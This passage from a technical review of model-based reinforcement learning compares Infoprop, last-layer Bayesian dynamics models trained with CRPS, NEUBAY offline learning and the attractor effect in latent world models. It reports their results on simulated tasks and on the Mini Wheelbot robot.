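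With plenty of data, Infoprop worked as intended. After 120,000 steps on Hopper, MBPO's 11-step rollouts had spread widely, while Infoprop's stayed close to the real data for up to 100 steps. Policies trained on Infoprop rollouts matched or beat MACURA's on most tasks and clearly beat MBPO's. But on the ant, rollouts got shorter during training, which Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute to a model that overfitted its earliest data and then generalised poorly. On the humanoid, returns became unstable.

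More accurate simulated data did not always lead to better policies. On Hopper, tightening the one-step limit from the 99% to the 97% level gave the most accurate simulated data but unstable returns, while loosening it to 99.99% made learning steadier. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, to the policy and value networks removed the instability even at 97%.

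### The Mini Wheelbot and its baseline

The racing run on the Mini Wheelbot, described in the first section, used Infoprop. The robot is a good candidate for long rollouts because the benefit of a motor command may arrive many steps later. It has one wheel to drive and one to balance, and Hose, Weisgerber and Trimpe (2025) show in *The Mini Wheelbot* that near its balance point no linear controller can set the direction it faces. It can turn only indirectly, through gyroscopic effects or by driving in a curve. Subhasish and colleagues had the model predict only the robot's own motion from a short history of states and torques. They calculated the position of the track from its known shape.

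The learned policy reached a top speed of 0.97 m/s, compared with 0.33 m/s for the model-predictive controller, and completed more than three times as many laps. That controller is a neural network that imitates a planner with a physical model of the robot. It was built to follow speed and direction commands, here from a person with a joystick, and not to race. Nobody had designed a racing controller for this robot before. The result comes from one training run. It shows that a policy trained in a learned model can race on real hardware, but not how much the limits on the rollouts contributed, because Infoprop was not compared with shorter or unlimited rollouts on the robot.

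Subhasish and colleagues do not state the control rate, so the number of transitions in the 11 minutes has to be estimated. At 100 steps per second it would be 66,000, and the first full lap, after six minutes, would have come at about 36,000. Even at 20 steps per second, the total would be 13,200, more than 50 times the data in ten cart-pole episodes.

### Networks that are Bayesian only in the last layer

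An ensemble needs several networks at every simulated step. A cheaper design uses one network and treats only its last layer as uncertain:

$$s' = s + W^\top h(s) + \nu, \qquad \nu \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma).$$

Here $h$ is all the earlier layers, which have fixed weights, and $W$ has a Gaussian posterior. Given $h$, the model is a linear regression, so the one-step prediction has a closed form. Drawing $W$ once and using it for the whole rollout is enough to make the rollout follow one consistent function.

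Fixing the weights before the last layer can make the model overconfident. In the linear example, the action during the first episode was always −0.4 times the state, so a network could fit the data perfectly with a single feature equal to the state. Bayesian regression on that feature would predict 0.80 for the untried push, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The true value is 0.5, three standard deviations away. The exact posterior over both coefficients had a standard deviation of 0.57. The small cart-pole network would have 2,850 fixed weights and 200 uncertain ones in its last layer.

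Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, ask how to train such a network for long rollouts. The usual training scores one step at a time with the Gaussian likelihood. They keep the model and replace the likelihood with a loss $\ell$ of their choice, minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(W)}\Big[\sum_n \ell(W, \tau_n)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big),$$

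where each $\tau_n$ is a recorded stretch of a trajectory. The price is that $q$ no longer approximates the posterior given by Bayes' rule, and $\lambda$ becomes a setting to tune.

Their preferred loss is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is common in weather forecasting. For a forecast distribution $P$ and an outcome $y$ it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(P, y) = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|,$$

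with $X$ and $X'$ drawn independently from $P$. The first term penalises forecasts far from the outcome, and the second stops the forecast from collapsing to a point. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \sigma\Big[z\big(2\Phi(z) - 1\big) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big], \qquad z = \frac{y - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard Gaussian density and cumulative distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the score is 0.023 for a perfect mean, 0.060 for an error of 0.1 and 0.94 for an error of 1. The score grows roughly in proportion to large errors, whereas the Gaussian log-likelihood penalises their square. The CRPS gradient with respect to the mean never exceeds 1 in size. For the same two errors, the likelihood gradient is 10 and 100, so one outlier can dominate a training step.

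The version meant for long rollouts trains on the model's own predictions:

1. Take a recorded stretch of states and draw one $W$.
2. Start from the first state and feed each predicted mean back into the model.
3. At step $h$, use a Gaussian forecast with that mean and variance $h\Sigma$.
4. Score every forecast against the recorded state with the CRPS, add up the scores, and adjust the network.

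The variance in step 3 is an approximation that leaves out how the system amplifies or dampens earlier noise. If the system multiplies deviations by 1.1 at each step, the true standard deviation after 25 steps is 4.7 times the one used in training. Brunzema and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and use the approximation only for training.

One study compared losses on 18 simulated systems, 13 of them chaotic, changing only the loss. On the benchmark as a whole, every loss that scored several steps and trained stably beat the usual one-step likelihood, and the versions using the continuous ranked probability score beat the likelihood versions. Scoring the model's own rollouts with the likelihood failed on all the chaotic systems because the gradients blew up.

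They also trained on recorded data from the Mini Wheelbot. The table gives median errors.

| Training loss | Squared error, one step | Distance from the true state after 100 steps | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, one step | 0.005 | 0.371 | 1.4 |
| CRPS, each step from the real state | 0.005 | 0.200 | 2.0 |
| Likelihood, on the model's own rollout | 0.010 | 0.031 | 3.9 |
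| Earlier rollout method with a smoothed density | 0.009 | 0.026 | 3.7 |
| CRPS, on the model's own rollout | 0.010 | 0.021 | 3.9 |

After one step, the last model has twice the error of the first, but after 100 steps it has about an eighteenth as much. It stayed accurate for up to 700 steps, although it was trained on rollouts of only 40. Ranking the models by one-step error would nearly reverse their order after 100 steps.

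On several of the 18 systems, its predicted ranges contained the true trajectories less reliably than those of the earlier smoothed-density method. A larger $\lambda$ can improve this coverage, and Brunzema and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda$ on held-out data. None of the 18 systems takes an action as input, and the experiments include no policy, so they do not show whether better long-range forecasts would lead to better control. They also include no comparison with an ensemble or a Gaussian process.

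### Hundreds of steps without a penalty

MACURA and Infoprop assume that a policy needs protection from the model's errors. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism* that too much protection can be the problem. Their method, NEUBAY, drops the two usual safeguards in offline learning, which are an uncertainty penalty like MOPO's and very short rollouts.

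The NEUBAY paper introduces the idea with a machine with two levers. The data covers only one lever, which pays out half the time. A policy trained with a large uncertainty penalty always pulls the known lever. NEUBAY's policy has a memory and trains on many possible machines, so it tries the unknown lever briefly and keeps pulling it if it pays more. The penalised policy does slightly better than NEUBAY's when the unknown lever pays less, and much worse when it pays more.

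For robots, NEUBAY trains 100 networks. It draws one for each rollout and keeps it to the end, so the simulated system behaves consistently and the policy can learn to recognise which system it is in. Layer normalisation in the networks limits how far one step can move the state. Without it, predictions on half-cheetah diverged after about ten steps. A rollout still ends when the networks disagree more than they do on any recorded transition. A quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the dataset.

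Stricter limits made the results much worse. The table shows the average policy score when rollouts end once disagreement reaches the highest value in the dataset, or the level that 99.9%, 99% or 90% of recorded transitions stay below.

| Benchmark | Highest | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
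| Robot hand | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| Ant in a maze | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

Ni and colleagues attribute the failures to overestimated values. After $H$ simulated steps, the learner adds up the simulated rewards and then adds its own estimate of all later rewards, multiplied by $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 90% of an error in that estimate remains after 10 steps, 53% after 64 and 8% after 256. Offline learning collects no new data to correct the estimate, so its errors can compound when rollouts are short.

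This probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Infoprop, which works well with a limit at the 99% level. Its agent keeps collecting real data, which soon correct a policy that pursues rewards that exist only in the model. NEUBAY also measures disagreement differently and needs many networks. With 5 networks instead of 100, its score on the first benchmark fell from 80.1 to 65.9.

NEUBAY did not beat the best cautious methods overall. The best of them averaged 83.6 on the first benchmark and 73.3 on the second, though NEUBAY set new records on seven of 33 datasets. It was weakest on narrow data, where it ranked among the best on only three of 15 datasets. Adding a penalty raised its score from 54 to 106 on one of these, recorded from a half-trained Hopper policy, and from 21 to 36 on a narrow set of human demonstrations with the robot hand. These cases are the most relevant to learning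 from scratch, because a few episodes from one policy are also narrow data.

### When uncertainty falls as the error grows

All these limits work only if the uncertainty rises when the rollout goes wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that it often fails to rise in models that learn from camera images. Such a model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state. They tested the type used in the Dreamer family of agents on four simulated tasks, including the cart-pole swing-up, after a million steps of training. To measure uncertainty, they trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state and applied MACURA's disagreement measure.

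One experiment simulated 50 steps from each of the most and least familiar starting states. A decoder translated the latent states into body positions, and the true simulator replayed the same actions for comparison. The position error grew steadily from both kinds of start. For familiar starts, the uncertainty stayed low throughout. For unfamiliar starts, it began high and quickly fell to the same low level.

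Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model pulls rollouts back towards latent states that are well covered by its training data. As a one-variable example, suppose the real system stays at 3, where there is no data, and the model halves the distance to 0 at every step. After five steps the simulated state is 0.09, an error of 2.9, but it is in the middle of the data, where all the networks agree. A one-step measure of uncertainty cannot detect this error, because the model correctly predicts what happens from 0.09, even though the real system is still at 3.

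The simulated rewards were also systematically too high, apparently because the familiar regions are those that a good policy visits. A policy trained on such rollouts would learn that it recovers from mistakes without having to correct them. MACURA's limit could end these rollouts only in their first few steps, whereas Infoprop's running total would at least still include the uncertainty from those steps.

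For comparison, Berger and colleagues ran an Infoprop ensemble that predicts the physical state of a half-cheetah. Its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty was high when it started from an unfamiliar state. This contrast rests on a two-dimensional picture of a few rollouts, and they describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding. The attractor also arose in models trained on a million steps, so its presence does not indicate scarce data.

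### One episode

The methods differ in how much data they had, what the model was and what the rollouts were for:

| Method | Real data | Model | Rollout ends | Use of the rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACURA | 125,000 to 400,000 steps | Seven networks | At high disagreement, or after 10 steps | Training a policy that keeps collecting data |
| Infoprop on the Mini Wheelbot | 11 minutes | Ensemble | At a limit on information lost | The same, on a real robot |
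| Last layer trained on rollouts | Recorded trajectories | One network, Bayesian in its last layer | At a chosen length | Forecasting only |
| NEUBAY | Fixed datasets | 100 networks | Above the highest disagreement in the data | Training a policy offline |
| Biased Dreams | 1,000,000 steps | Latent model and five extra networks | After 50 steps | Testing the uncertainty |

None of these experiments trained a policy on one or a few episodes and measured the result. The closest are the pendulum test, which used 1,700 transitions but did not train a policy, and the first minutes on the Mini Wheelbot, which began with a minute of driving under a working controller.

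The limits would behave differently with so little data. Infoprop sets its one-step limit at the 99th percentile of the values for the recorded transitions. With 25 transitions, that is the largest value, which is also NEUBAY's rule, so a single unusual transition sets the limit. The ensemble has also trained on those transitions, so its disagreement on them may be unrealistically small. The limit would then be so low that almost every rollout would end at once, and the policy would learn little from the model.

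How well a limit works also depends on the posterior. In the linear example, suppose the first episode included one state of size 2. Under the exact posterior, the largest standard deviation on the recorded transitions is then 0.20, and the standard deviation for the untried push is 0.57. A limit set at the largest recorded value therefore ends the rollout before the policy can exploit the wrong sign of $b$. Under the mean-field posterior, the two values are 0.28 and 0.26, so the rollout continues and the policy trains on a prediction of 0.96 where the true value is 0.5.

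Ending rollouts early also keeps the agent from learning about states beyond the limit, so it needs another way to reach them. MACURA and Infoprop add random noise to the agent's actions in the real environment. The noise is correlated from one step to the next, which moves the agent further from its usual path. In their 2026 overview, Frauenknecht and colleagues describe using the same limit for the opposite purpose, to keep the agent out of uncertain states. A filter changes any action that would lead to a failure or into such states, and it relaxes as the data grows. It cut failures during training by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that only limit their average number. On a cart-pole after one episode, such a filter would keep the pole hanging down, because the model is uncertain about the upright position.
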